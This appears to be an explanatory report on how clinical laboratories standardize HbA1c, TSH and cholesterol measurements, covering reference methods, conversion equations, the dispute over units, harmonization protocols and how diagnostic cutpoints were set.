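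Three methods (the G8, Dimension Vista and Vitros analysers) account for about three quarters of the variation due to calibration on the 8.01% sample. If their manufacturers removed the bias, the total CV for that sample would drop from 2.7% to about 2.1%, below the guideline's goal, even if no laboratory became more precise.

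## Why did a more specific HbA1c method give lower numbers, and which units should be reported?

The targets in CAP's HbA1c surveys are on the scale of the DCCT, whose method counts some haemoglobin that is not HbA1c. To build a scale from pure materials, chemists needed a method that measured HbA1c alone. The IFCC set up a working group to develop one in the mid-1990s and approved the group's method in 2001. The new method gave results nearly two percentage points lower than the DCCT method did on the same blood.

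### What the IFCC method measures

A haemoglobin molecule has four protein chains, two alpha and two beta, and each beta chain starts with the amino acid valine. The working group defined HbA1c as haemoglobin with glucose irreversibly attached to that valine on one or both beta chains. According to NGSP's *International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) Standardization of HbA1c*, haemoglobin with glucose attached at other sites counts as HbA1c only if it also meets this definition.

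Jeppsson, Kobold and colleagues (2002), in *Approved IFCC Reference Method for the Measurement of HbA1c in Human Blood*, describe the method, which has four main steps:

1. The chemist adds an enzyme, endoproteinase Glu-C, that cuts the first six amino acids off each beta chain. Each of these short fragments either has glucose on its valine or does not.
2. The chemist runs the mixture through a liquid chromatography column to separate the fragments from the rest of the protein.
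3. The chemist measures the glycated and unglycated fragments. Some laboratories use mass spectrometry, which distinguishes them because the attached glucose makes a fragment heavier. Others use capillary electrophoresis, in which an electric field pulls the fragments through a thin tube at different speeds.
4. The chemist calculates the ratio of glycated to unglycated fragments and compares it with the ratios from calibrators of known composition.

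The Association for Laboratory Medicine, a British professional body, explains that cutting off the end of the chain avoids the various forms that arise when glucose attaches at other sites. Jeppsson and colleagues found that mass spectrometry and capillary electrophoresis gave identical results. In trials across Europe, Japan and the United States, the coefficient of variation was 0.5% to 2% within laboratories and 1.4% to 2.3% between them.

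To make the calibrators, chemists isolate pure HbA1c and pure HbA0, which is haemoglobin without the attached glucose, from human blood and mix them in known proportions. If a mixture with 50 millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin gives a fragment ratio of 0.0400, and a patient's blood gives 0.0424, the patient's value is 53 mmol/mol, or 5.3%, assuming the ratio rises in proportion to HbA1c. Chemists can make new calibrators this way whenever they need to, so the scale does not depend on keeping one old method running.

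The pure mixtures are not commutable with routine analysers, so manufacturers can't calibrate with them directly. *HbA1c method performance* (English and Lenters-Westra) describes how a Dutch laboratory produces eight pools of patients' blood each year from at least ten donors. All the laboratories in the IFCC network measure the pools, and manufacturers use the results to calibrate their own materials. The network had 14 laboratories when *The IFCC Reference Measurement System for HbA1c* (Weykamp, John and colleagues) reviewed its first six years, and it later grew to 21.

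Some small analysers measure frozen pools differently from fresh blood. In a 2014 evaluation of seven point-of-care instruments, three had this commutability problem with the frozen calibrators and read low on patients' fresh blood. The Dutch laboratory therefore sends fresh samples to manufacturers that can't use frozen ones.

### Why the numbers came out lower

The IFCC method gives lower numbers because it excludes other forms of haemoglobin that leave the trial's column together with HbA1c. Blood that measures 7.0% by the trial's method measures about 5.3% by the IFCC method, so roughly a quarter of what the trial counted as HbA1c was something else. For cholesterol, CDC's and NIST's methods differed by only about 1.5% of the result, which was small enough for doctors to ignore.

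Sweden and Japan had national scales of their own, based on columns that were more specific than the trial's but still counted some other material. Hoelzel, Weykamp and colleagues (2004), in *IFCC reference system for measurement of hemoglobin A(1c) in human blood*, compared the IFCC method with the American, Swedish and Japanese ones and found a "firm and reproducible link" with each. The conversion equations that NGSP lists give these values for the same blood:

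| IFCC (mmol/mol) | IFCC (%) | United States, trial's scale (%) | Japan, former scale (%) | Sweden, former scale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 48 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| 53 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| 97 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.5 |

A patient who moved from Sweden to the United States could therefore go from 6.1% to 7.0% without any change in blood glucose.

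NGSP describes the IFCC percentages as 1.5 to 2 points lower across the whole range, but the gap shrinks from 1.9 points in the top row of the table to 1.3 in the bottom row. The range for healthy people is also lower on the IFCC scale. Jeppsson gave a tentative range of 2.8% to 3.8%, based on 120 people without diabetes, which is about 4.7% to 5.6% on the trial's scale.

### The master equation

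The formula that links the IFCC scale to the trial's is called the master equation:

NGSP (%) = 0.09148 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.152

For 53 mmol/mol, the first term is 4.848, and adding 2.152 gives 7.00%. For 48 mmol/mol, the first term is 4.391 and the result is 6.54%, which laboratories report as 6.5%.

The constant 2.152 is roughly what the trial's method would read for blood with no HbA1c, which nobody has. If the other material added the same amount at every level, the multiplier would be 0.1, because 10 mmol/mol is 1%. It is a little smaller, so the gap between the two scales narrows as HbA1c rises.

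Whole percentages are easy to convert without a calculator. Subtracting 2 from the percentage gives the first part of the IFCC number, and subtracting 2 again gives its last digit. For example, 7% gives 5 and 3, or 53 mmol/mol, and 10% gives 8 and 6, or 86 mmol/mol. The rule matches the equation for every whole percentage from 4 to 13.

Rounding can change whether a patient reaches a cutpoint. Both 47 and 48 mmol/mol round to 6.5% when converted, and 6.5% is the cutpoint for diagnosing diabetes. A patient at 47 mmol/mol would therefore reach the cutpoint in percent but not in mmol/mol, where it is 48.

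The equation is only useful if the relationship between the methods stays the same, which the NGSP and IFCC networks check by comparing results twice a year. If the trial's method began to read 0.1 points high, blood at 53 mmol/mol would average 7.1% instead of 7.0%, and the error would show up in successive comparisons. The IFCC network can check its results against newly purified calibrators, so it can help show which method has changed. For that reason NGSP calls the IFCC network its "secondary anchor".

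English and Lenters-Westra report that all the major manufacturers calibrate their instruments to the IFCC method and use the equation to calculate the percentage, so any error in the equation would now directly affect patients' results. A laboratory that reports 7.0% has usually not measured the other material. The equation adds the average amount, so the trial's column would have given a different number for a person whose blood contains an unusual amount.

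### Why the same laboratory has two CVs

Changing the scale also changes how precise a laboratory appears. A CV is the scatter divided by the mean, and the constant in the master equation raises the mean without adding scatter. Suppose an analyser's results have a standard deviation of 1 mmol/mol at a mean of 53. The CV is 1.9% in IFCC units but 1.3% on the trial's scale, where the standard deviation is 0.091 points and the mean is 7.0.

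*Whole Blood Donation Affects the Interpretation of Hemoglobin A1c* reports that one analyser had a CV of 0.69% in IFCC units and 0.41% on the trial's scale. The gap is wider than in the example because the effect grows as HbA1c falls.

The same error is a larger percentage of the result in IFCC units than on the trial's scale, so comparisons between the networks and their quality limits have to allow for the units. The IFCC laboratories' between-laboratory CV of 1.4% to 2.3% would be about 1.0% to 1.6% on the trial's scale at 53 mmol/mol, which is close to the monthly averages of below 1.6% that NGSP (2019) reported for its own network. An IFCC task force allows a total error of 5 mmol/mol at a level of 50 mmol/mol, which is 10% of the result in IFCC units but only about 6.8% on the trial's scale.

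### The dispute over units

In 2004 the main American, European and international diabetes associations set up a working group to decide how laboratories should report HbA1c. The group considered three choices: the lower IFCC numbers, the trial's numbers, or an average blood glucose calculated from HbA1c.

Reporting the IFCC result as a percentage was risky because patients and doctors would have seen a familiar unit with a new meaning. A patient who had learned to aim for 7% might have kept that target after the change. But an IFCC result of 7% equals about 8.6% on the DCCT scale, close to the average of about 9% in that trial's ordinary-treatment group. The patient would have thought the treatment was working while facing a much higher risk of complications.

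A short Swedish report suggested that this could happen in practice. Ragnar Hanas, a paediatrician in Uddevalla, published it in *Diabetes Care* in 2002, on the psychological effect of changing the HbA1c reporting scale. According to a summary by MDedge, a medical news service, the report found that patients' diabetes control worsened. In *2010 Consensus Statement on the Worldwide Standardization of the Hemoglobin A1c Measurement*, Hanas and John (2010) wrote more cautiously that lower percentages might lead to poorer control in some patients.

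The IFCC chose to report its results in mmol/mol. A result such as 53 is hard to mistake for a percentage on the old scale, and the unit belongs to the international system of units (SI), which laboratories use for many other tests. English and Lenters-Westra also claim that European law requires SI units where possible, but they don't cite the law. European law does require manufacturers to trace their calibrators to the best available reference, which for HbA1c is the IFCC method, but an analyser can meet that requirement and still report a percentage.

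Supporters of mmol/mol also argued that the new numbers would last. A British clinician, writing on Diabetes on the Net, expected that they would never need to change again because they now follow the true HbA1c concentration, and compared the change to replacing an hourglass with an atomic clock. Researchers who study how quickly glucose attaches to haemoglobin also have reason to prefer the IFCC value because it refers to one defined molecule. *Estimation of the hemoglobin glycation rate constant* uses it in its calculations for this reason.

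The main argument for keeping percentages was that doctors knew what 7% and 9% had meant for patients in the DCCT, and treatment guidelines used those numbers. Patients had also spent years learning them. Another article on Diabetes on the Net objected that people with diabetes had taken no part in the decision to change the units, and that nobody had mentioned their preference.

The best evidence on whether the new units harmed patients comes from Britain. *Glycemic Control in the 12 Months following a Change to SI Hemoglobin* (Rigby, Atkin and colleagues, 2013) compared two groups of patients with a raised HbA1c result, above 8%: 4,316 who had received it as a percentage and 4,396 who had received it in mmol/mol. HbA1c later fell by a median of 0.2 percentage points in both groups. The change for the middle half of patients ranged from −0.9 to +0.3 points in the first group and from −0.8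 to +0.3 in the second.

The British finding is consistent with the Swedish report, because the British patients received a number that looked completely different, while the Swedish concern was about lower numbers in the same unit. Together, the two reports support changing the unit if the numbers have to change. However, the British study followed patients for only a year, and a median may not reflect a small group who misunderstood their results.

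The dispute was hard to settle because the two sides wanted different things from a measurement. The IFCC method had a better definition of HbA1c, but no large trial had linked its results to damage to patients' eyes and kidneys. The trial's method had that evidence but measured a mixture that no one could define exactly. A stable equation for converting results between the two methods let laboratories calibrate to the defined molecule and still use the risks that the trial had found.

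### Estimated average glucose

The American Diabetes Association favoured a third number, an estimate of the patient's average glucose. Many patients measure their blood glucose at home in mg/dL, and a laboratory result in the same unit would be easier to compare with those readings. To calculate it, researchers needed to know how HbA1c relates to average glucose.

The association and its European and international counterparts sponsored a study from 2006 to 2008, with 507 people at 10 centres, some with type 1 diabetes, some with type 2 and some with neither. According to *Relationship between HbA1c and Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Chinese Population*, the participants wore a glucose monitor for 48 hours at the start and again each month. They also tested their own blood seven times a day on at least three days a week. Over 12 weeks this gave about 2,700 glucose readings per person.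 The researchers fitted a straight line to the results:

estimated average glucose (mg/dL) = 28.7 × HbA1c (%) − 46.7

An HbA1c of 7.0% gives 154 mg/dL, and each further point adds about 29 mg/dL.

The line describes groups of people better than individuals, because HbA1c accounted for only 84% of the variation in average glucose between the participants. The University of Gothenburg's *different monitoring techniques for blood glucose control can give different results* reports that a patient with type 1 diabetes and an HbA1c of 52 mmol/mol, the target for most adults, may have an average glucose that corresponds to 60 mmol/mol. The formula converts those values to about 152 and 173 mg/dL. A doctor who relied on the HbA1c would give this patient too little treatment. HbA1c can also overstate a patient's average glucose, which could lead a doctor to push it dangerously low.

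The HbA1c result could be accurate in both cases. An estimated glucose is easier to understand, but it can be mistaken for a direct measurement of the patient's glucose.

### What the organisations agreed and what countries did

On 4 May 2007 the diabetes associations and the IFCC approved a joint statement in Milan. *Implementation of the HbA1c IFCC unit from the laboratory to the consumer* (2013), an account of New Zealand's change of units, lists the statement's main terms. Laboratories were to report HbA1c both in mmol/mol and as a percentage from the master equation, "globally as soon as possible". If the average-glucose study met criteria set in advance, they would also report average glucose. Haigh (2007) adds that treatment guidelines were to give their goals in all three forms.

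The groups met again in Montreal in October 2009 and published a revised statement in eight journals the next year. They kept the two units and specified whole numbers for mmol/mol and one decimal place for percentages. This makes the two about equally precise, since 1 mmol/mol is roughly 0.09 percentage points. They also asked journals to require authors to report both units, so that readers could compare new studies with old ones.

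The 2010 statement dropped the requirement to report average glucose. Hanas and John explain that researchers had not studied every population group well enough, although doctors could still use the estimate when talking to patients. One large centre had withdrawn from the study, which reduced its coverage. The American Diabetes Association and the American Association for Clinical Chemistry nevertheless recommended that American laboratories report the estimate alongside the percentage.

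The agreement on two units did not last. By the next meeting, in Dubai in December 2011, some countries had dropped percentages, while laboratories in the United States were not using mmol/mol. The groups reached no new consensus, but they agreed that each country should use a single approach, because mixing units within a country could put patients at risk.

Sweden reported both its old percentage and mmol/mol for the last four months of 2010. British laboratories began reporting a percentage and mmol/mol together in 2009, and most had moved to mmol/mol alone by 2015. Patient.info's *HbA1c converter*, a British page for patients, gives mmol/mol as the unit in the United Kingdom and most of Europe.

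Japan instead moved to the American scale. Its old scale read about 0.4 points lower, so 6.6% in Tokyo meant 7.0% in New York. Japanese doctors began to see American-scale values in 2010, and since April 2014 they have used only those. English and Lenters-Westra call this "a step back" scientifically. But patients and doctors no longer have to deal with two percentages that mean different things, and Japan's reference material still has IFCC values.

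American surveys in 2026 still set their targets as percentages. *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China (2022 edition)* lists mmol/mol as the international unit and the percentage as the common one. A patient who moves between countries may therefore still need a conversion table, but the master equation gives consistent conversions in both directions, to within rounding.

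## How can laboratories be brought into agreement when no reference method exists?

Chemists can purify cholesterol and weigh it, and the IFCC could define HbA1c as a single molecule. Most substances that laboratories measure lack such a starting point. A university hospital commonly measures about 700 substances, according to Theodorsson, and only a minority of results in laboratory medicine trace back to the international system of units. Survey organisers face the same problem. According to *Spanish society of laboratory medicine external quality assurance programmes*, only one of the society's 29 programmes used samples similar to patients' blood with targets from a reference method.

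### Why most tests have no reference method

Thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) is an example of a substance with no reference method. The pituitary gland releases TSH to make the thyroid gland work harder. A high TSH usually means that the thyroid is underactive, and a low one that it is overactive. TSH is a protein with sugar groups attached, and the sugar groups vary from one molecule to the next. A blood sample therefore contains many slightly different molecules, and purifying one of them would give a standard for that one only.

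Laboratories measure TSH by immunoassay, in which antibodies bind the hormone and a label produces a signal that depends on how much is bound. Each manufacturer chooses its own antibodies, which may bind some forms of TSH better than others, so in practice the antibodies define what the test measures.

That may not be what a doctor wants to know. In the 1930s researchers tested for TSH by injecting pituitary extracts into guinea pigs and examining their thyroid glands to see what the hormone did. Immunoassays can't tell active TSH from the inactive forms that a diseased pituitary typically releases, as Van Uytfanghe, Ehrenkranz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Thyroid Stimulating Hormone and Thyroid Hormones (Triiodothyronine and Thyroxine)*, a review for the American Thyroid Association.

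Some newer tests may partly avoid the problem. Cancer laboratories mostly lack an accepted reference method for measuring fragments of tumour DNA in blood, but *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies* suggests digital PCR, which counts individual DNA molecules, as a candidate for well-defined mutations. TSH can't be counted that way because its molecules are not all alike.

### What can stand at the top of the chain

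ISO 17511, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets the rules for traceability in medical tests. Theodorsson lists five kinds of reference that a result can trace back to:

| Reference | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit of the international system | Moles of pure cholesterol |
| Certified reference material | NIST's frozen serum for cholesterol |
| Reference method | The DCCT's column method for HbA1c |
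| International conventional material | The World Health Organization's TSH preparation |
| Samples with values from a harmonization protocol | A panel of patients' serum for TSH |

The last two are for substances that no one can weigh out in pure form. With a conventional material, the World Health Organization (WHO) seals a batch of the substance in ampoules and assigns each ampoule a number of international units. This assignment defines the unit, so if a chemist dissolves the contents of a 10 milli-international unit (mIU) ampoule in a litre of liquid, the liquid contains 10 mIU/L, however many molecules that is.

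A scale like this depends on a physical stock. In 1970 WHO established a preparation of antibodies against thyroglobulin, a thyroid protein, which manufacturers widely used to calibrate their tests. WHO (2024) reports that the stock had run out and that its experts had in 2021 approved a project to replace it.

The supply of TSH reference material is adequate, since WHO is on its fourth standard, but the material doesn't behave like patients' serum in many immunoassays. *Standardisation and harmonisation of thyroid-stimulating hormone measurements* (2024) attributes the poor agreement between TSH tests in the past to this lack of commutability.

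### An example with three methods and five samples

The alternative is harmonization, in which manufacturers adjust their methods to match the average results on a shared panel of patients' serum. Suppose three methods measure five samples, with these invented results in mIU/L:

| Sample | Method A | Method B | Method C | Average | A after | B after | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
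| 2 | 1.64 | 1.96 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.20 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 4.68 | 6.00 | 7.32 | 6.00 | 5.85 | 6.00 | 6.10 |
| 5 | 8.00 | 9.80 | 12.20 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.80 | 10.17 |

Method A reads 80% of the average on these samples, method B 100% and method C 120%. Dividing A's results by 0.8 and C's by 1.2 gives the recalibrated results in the last three columns. Before recalibration, C read about 50% higher than A. Afterwards, no result was more than 4% from the average.

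Suppose a chemist later invents a reference method and finds that the true values were 1.2, 2.4, 4.8, 7.2 and 12.0. Method C had been almost exactly right, and the recalibration made it about 17% too low. If the true values were instead 0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 4.8 and 8.0, method A had been right and all three methods now read 25% too high. The table is the same in both cases, so it can't show which method was closest to the truth.

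Something similar happened with free thyroxine, the unbound part of the thyroid's main hormone, which does have a reference method, run by CDC. *Evaluation of the Current State of Thyroid Hormone Testing in Human Serum* (Ribera, Sugahara and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 free thyroxine tests with that method on serum from 40 people. All 21 read low, with a median bias of −17.1%. If there had been no reference method and manufacturers had adjusted their tests to match the average of all 21, the tests would have agreed on results that were roughly 17% too low.

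Theodorsson also warns that a method whose results differ from the rest may be better at separating sick patients from healthy ones. Organisers should therefore think carefully before excluding it and reconsider what they are trying to measure.

### The international protocol

ISO 21151, published in 2020, sets out how to run such a project. It applies when no reference method or suitable material exists, including when a material exists but isn't commutable. As Theodorsson describes it, the work has seven steps:

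1. An international organisation sets the conditions for taking part, such as how much a method's results may scatter and whether they rise in proportion to the substance.
2. It collects samples, preferably from individual patients, and records the donors' health and how staff collected and stored the blood.
3. Manufacturers measure the samples with their existing calibration.
4. The organisation assigns one value to each sample by an agreed calculation.
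5. Each manufacturer works out a correction and applies it to its calibrators or directly to the results.
6. Manufacturers measure a separate set of samples to confirm that the corrected methods agree.
7. The organisation monitors agreement for years or decades and prepares replacement samples.

The separate set in step 6 matters because a correction always looks good on the samples used to calculate it. In the standard's worked example, four methods measure samples from 80 patients to find the corrections and samples from another 40 to estimate the remaining uncertainty.

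### How the TSH project worked

An IFCC committee began comparing TSH tests before the standard existed. In its first study, Thienpont, Van Uytfanghe and colleagues (2010) compared 16 immunoassays on 40 serums, and 13 of the assays averaged within 10% of the overall mean. Most of the serums came from healthy people, so nobody knew whether the assays would agree on patients with thyroid disease.

Thienpont, Van Uytfanghe and colleagues (2014), in *A Progress Report of the IFCC Committee for Standardization of Thyroid Function*, filled that gap with 94 samples from patients with a range of thyroid conditions, measured with fourteen tests. The committee wanted a robust average, one that a few strange results would not distort. In the invented example, if method C had reported 40 for sample 5 because of an interfering substance, the plain average would have risen from 10 to about 19. The committee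 looked for results more than three standard deviations from a method's usual pattern, replaced them with values that fitted the pattern, and recalculated the average until it settled. It replaced 29 of 1,218 results.

Every test's results had a correlation of at least 0.995 with the average. The committee took this as evidence that the antibodies respond to the different forms of TSH in much the same way, which made a common scale reasonable.

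The largest study is *Harmonization of serum thyroid-stimulating hormone measurements paves the way for the adoption* (Thienpont, Van Uytfanghe and colleagues, 2017). Fourteen manufacturers measured samples from 101 patients twice each, together with their own master calibrators. The committee used a more elaborate statistical model to calculate a target for each sample and sent the targets to the manufacturers, who then assigned new values to their master calibrators.

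For samples between 0.5 and 5 mIU/L, recalibration reduced the CV of the methods' averages from 9.5% to 4.2%. The methods had ranged from 15% below the target to 19% above it, and afterwards they ranged from about 8% below to 7% above. Agreement remained poorer below 0.5 mIU/L, where doctors look for an overactive thyroid, with methods still ranging from 21% below the target to 16% above it.

These figures come from the samples that the manufacturers had used to recalibrate, so they probably overstate the improvement. A separate group of 120 Americans without signs of thyroid disease provided a better test. The manufacturers measured their serum at least six months later, 12 of the 14 with a different batch of reagent. The new calibration cut the CV from 11.9% to 4.8%, so most of the improvement carried over to new samples.

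### What happened to the reference ranges

Laboratories print the normal range, also called the reference range, beside each TSH result. Because the 14 methods measured the same 120 people, any difference between their ranges had to come from the measurement. The two most distant methods were Mindray's CL-2000i and LSI Medience's STACIA:

| Method | Range before (mIU/L) | Range after (mIU/L) |
|---|---|---|
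| Mindray CL-2000i | 0.63–5.14 | 0.50–4.07 |
| LSI Medience STACIA | 0.36–3.01 | 0.47–3.97 |
| All 14 methods combined | 0.51–4.14 | 0.56–4.27 |

Scaled by the upper limits, a patient's result of 4.0 mIU/L on both recalibrated instruments would have been about 5.1 on Mindray's and 3.0 on LSI Medience's before recalibration. Some guidelines discuss a fixed cutpoint of 4.5 mIU/L for adults, so one hospital might have considered treatment and another might not have.

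A single TSH range for everyone is still some way off, because normal TSH varies with age, ethnicity and iodine intake, and 120 Americans can't represent all that variation. Individual results also remain less reliable than the averages. Only eight of the 14 methods met the committee's 23.8% limit for total error, and for each of the other six, between 7% and 15% of results fell outside it.

### Why adoption has been slow

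Recalibration changes the numbers that doctors see. Judging by the upper limits in the table, Mindray's results would fall by about a fifth and LSI Medience's would rise by about a third. Doctors would also see a mix of old and new numbers until every manufacturer had switched, so Thienpont and colleagues wanted laboratories, regulators, medical societies, drug companies and patients to agree on one date for all manufacturers to switch. They expected TSH to be easier than free thyroxine, because recalibration would significantly affect only three or four of their 14 tests for TSH, while most free thyroxine results would rise by 15% to 50%.

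Manufacturers also need approval for a new calibration in each country where they sell the test. JCTLM (2020) argues that simpler and more uniform regulations would bring the benefits to patients sooner. In 2023 Van Uytfanghe and colleagues still advised doctors to read each result against the range for that manufacturer's instrument. *Harmonization of thyroid function test measurements across multiple immunoassay platforms*, a 2025 report by Cho, Kang and colleagues from Kyung Hee University in Seoul, also describes significant variability.

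The CDC comparison is more encouraging. Ten of the 17 TSH tests were within the US limits on all 39 samples, and the worst was within them on 31. The tests' median bias of −1.2% against their own average is weaker evidence, because results as a group always lie close to their own average. Using their own reference ranges, the tests all agreed on whether a person was low, normal or high for 33 samples. Recalibrating them on paper to the common average reduced this to 32, so it would have brought no further benefit. Ribera and colleagues did not establish whether manufacturers had already adopted the committee's targets or had improved for other reasons.

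### Who chooses the tests

In 2010 the American Association for Clinical Chemistry held a conference on agreement between laboratories. This led to the International Consortium for Harmonization of Clinical Laboratory Results (ICHCLR), which was formed in 2013 mainly to deal with tests that have no reference method. Its oversight group ranks tests by medical importance and technical feasibility of harmonization, and tries to keep organisations from duplicating one another's work. The consortium also proposed the standard that became ISO 21151.

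Its website lists tests with their priority, the reason for that priority, their current state of agreement and the organisations working on them. The list had 131 entries in February 2021, including some tests that have reference methods.

The consortium (ICHCLR) can't make anyone recalibrate. Myers's *International Consortium for Harmonization of Clinical Laboratory Results An Update* describes start-up grants of $5,000 to $15,000, enough for a planning meeting or a first experiment. Theodorsson notes that no international body has a mandate from regulators to coordinate this work, and would like ICHCLR or a similar body to be formally recognized. The work on TSH had a committee willing to continue for years and manufacturers that paid for the samples and the statistics, but a less common test may have neither.

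### A hormone that has been harder to harmonize

Anti-Müllerian hormone (AMH) comes from the ovaries, and fertility clinics measure it to estimate how a woman will respond to treatment. Laboratories report it in nanograms, but *Establishment of a WHO Reference Reagent for anti-Mullerian hormone* describes the origin of this scale as unclear, so it may not be based on a weighed amount of the hormone. Later tests were calibrated to the same scale using serum that earlier tests had already measured.

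Moving to a properly weighed scale might bring laboratories into agreement, but it could also change patients' doses, because doctors already use the old numbers to set them. Regulators have approved Roche's Elecsys AMH test for use with the fertility drug Rekovelle, whose dose depends partly on the result. If a new scale raised every result by 20%, the same woman would get a different dose unless the dosing formula changed at the same time. The DCCT's scale for HbA1c stayed in use for a similar reason, although in that case laboratories knew exactly which method had produced the numbers.

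### The weak points of a shared average

An average depends on which methods contribute to it. If method C left the market in the invented example, the average of A and B for sample 3 would be 3.6 instead of 4.0. The TSH committee compared a set of targets from 11 methods with a set from four, and the two differed by 0.6% on average. But at the lower end of the reference range, about 0.56 mIU/L, recalibrating to the 11-method targets gave results 8% to 9% higher, which exceeded the committee's 7.8% limit for bias.

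The committee still chose the four-method targets, with the agreement of nearly all the manufacturers. To stop the average from moving, it keeps the samples' assigned values fixed. Manufacturers that join later calibrate to the existing panel without changing its targets. The average can then move only when the committee assigns values to a new panel, and the committee has not settled whether the same four methods will be stable enough to do that.

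The limited supply of blood was the main reason for using four methods. Each donor gave only about 50 mL, and the measurements by 14 manufacturers nearly used up the first panel. The four methods therefore measured a second panel of 95 samples in the same run as the first, which put both on the same scale. A British institute now stores the second panel. The committee plans to measure each new panel alongside the old one before the old one runs out.

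In *Percentile transformation and recalibration functions allow harmonization of thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) immunoassay*, Padoan, Clerico and colleagues tried an approach that needs no panel. They took 125,419 TSH results that seven laboratories had already produced with three immunoassays and matched them by rank. If a tenth of patients are above 4.0 in one laboratory and a tenth are above 4.8 in another, the method treats the two values as equal. This is cheap, but it assumes that the laboratories serve similar patients. A laboratory that tests many people with thyroid disease would have its results wrongly lowered.

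Agreement also has to hold in daily use. *The influence of calibration on bias in quality control and patient results* reports that one analyser's readings on TSH control samples shifted by about 8% on average when the laboratory recalibrated it. That shift is as large as the gap between some harmonized methods and their target, though it may be smaller in patients' serum.

Methods that agree on most patients can still disagree on those whose blood behaves unusually. *Instability of harmonized thyroid‐stimulating hormone immunoassays in clinical practice* (Uto, Bando and colleagues, 2023) compared four harmonized TSH tests on 431 patients. One test still responded very differently from the other three. Among 109 patients with mildly or moderately raised TSH, the other three tests disagreed significantly on 15, and three patients would have been misclassified. Those three were poorly nourished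 and in poor general health, possibly because of severe illness such as advanced cancer.

The TSH committee deliberately left severely ill and pregnant patients out of its panels. Immunoassays are known to perform poorly on their blood, and including it would have distorted the common scale for everyone else. The panels therefore provide no evidence that the harmonized scale works for these patients. When a result doesn't fit the patient's condition, Van Uytfanghe and colleagues advise doctors to suspect interference. Some specialised centres use mass spectrometry to resolve conflicting thyroid results.

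## When did one cholesterol or HbA1c value become good enough for a diagnosis?

Two TSH tests can give results that differ by a third and still classify most patients the same way, as long as each laboratory prints its own reference range. A cutpoint is the same number in every laboratory, so it doesn't adjust for such differences. Doctors received cutpoints for cholesterol while routine laboratories still disagreed widely, but the expert committees refused to set a diagnostic cutpoint for HbA1c until laboratories' results agreed much more closely.

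### Cholesterol got its cutpoints first

In 1984 experts convened by the US National Institutes of Health concluded that lowering high cholesterol reduces the risk of coronary heart disease. GAO gives most weight to a drug trial completed that year, which studied 3,806 middle-aged men whose cholesterol averaged 280 mg/dL. After 7.4 years, 7.0% of the men on the drug had suffered a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease, compared with 8.6% of those on a placebo.

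The trial showed that treatment helped men with very high cholesterol, but it did not show at what level treatment should start. The cutpoints of 200 and 240 mg/dL, which appeared in the first national treatment guideline in 1987, came largely from population studies. Among 361,000 men screened for another trial, those in the top tenth (above about 263 mg/dL) were four times as likely to die of heart disease as those in the bottom fifth (below 182). Risk rises with cholesterol, so choosing a cutpoint means judging how much risk justifies action. The average American adult was already above 200. By GAO's figures, the guidelines made 52 million adults candidates for a diet, and 12.7 million of them possible candidates for drugs, often for life.

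CDC had standardized the laboratories behind the research, but not the hospital laboratories that would now apply the cutpoints. In 1988, a year after critical articles in the press, the programme's laboratory panel wrote that "considerable inaccuracy in cholesterol testing exists". GAO credits the articles and the panel's report with drawing attention to the problem. The panel's 3% limits and CDC's reference network were meant to fix it.

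### HbA1c had to wait

Diabetes already had cutpoints for glucose. In 1979 an American expert group set them at 140 mg/dL after an overnight fast, or 200 mg/dL two hours after a drink containing 75 grams of glucose. The group admitted that this was "an arbitrary decision", because glucose levels showed no clear division between people with and without diabetes.

In 1997 a new committee looked for the blood sugar level at which eye damage begins. It used surveys of 1,018 Egyptians, 960 Pima Indians and 2,821 Americans that included eye exams and measurements of fasting glucose, two-hour glucose and HbA1c. The committee ranked each population by each measure and divided it into tenths. Eye damage was rare in the lower tenths, and within each population it began to rise in the same tenth for all three measures. The committee lowered the fasting glucose cutpoint from 140 to 126 mg/dL based on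 this evidence.

The surveys supported HbA1c as strongly as glucose, yet the committee advised against using HbA1c for diagnosis. Part of the reason, according to *International Expert Committee Report on the Role of the A1C Assay* (2009), was "the lack of assay standardization". NGSP was only a year old when the committee gave this advice. In a follow-up report in 2003, the committee accepted that NGSP had standardized the vast majority of American tests, but it still saw "disadvantages" and left its advice unchanged. This caution was reasonable, because some certified methods were still up to 0.8 points off target at the end of 2002.

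The 2009 committee, appointed by the American, European and international diabetes associations, reversed the advice. It concluded that "the accuracy and precision of A1C assays at least match those of glucose assays". Part of its case was that glucose testing was poor. In one analysis, 41% of glucose instruments had a significant bias, enough to misclassify 12% of patients. Glucose also falls by 3 to 10 mg/dL in a blood tube left for one to four hours at room temperature, even with a preservative. HbA1c is fairly stable, and patients don't have to fast for the test.

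If glucose instruments were as biased in 1997 as they were a decade later, the earlier committee held HbA1c to a standard that its preferred test did not meet. Unlike laboratories measuring HbA1c, though, those measuring glucose were all trying to measure the same substance.

The committee chose 6.5% from an analysis of about 28,000 people in nine countries. Moderate eye damage, which is more specific to diabetes than minor changes, was almost absent among the roughly 20,000 people below that level. The American Diabetes Association accepted the cutpoint in 2010. *Hemoglobin A1c measurement for the diagnosis of Type 2 diabetes in children*, a commentary from a committee of the Pediatric Endocrine Society, attributes the change to the growing number of laboratories that followed NGSP and to the link between HbA1c and eye damage. The World Health Organization mentioned the test's possible value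 in diabetes care in 1985 but did not accept it for diagnosis until 2011, and then only where laboratories had strict quality checks.

Waiting to set a diagnostic cutpoint did less harm for HbA1c than it would have for cholesterol, because doctors could diagnose diabetes with glucose in the meantime. Without a cholesterol cutpoint, they would have had no common rule for treating high cholesterol. The caution about HbA1c applied only to diagnosis. American doctors had been using HbA1c targets to guide treatment since 1994.

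### What a bias does at a cutpoint

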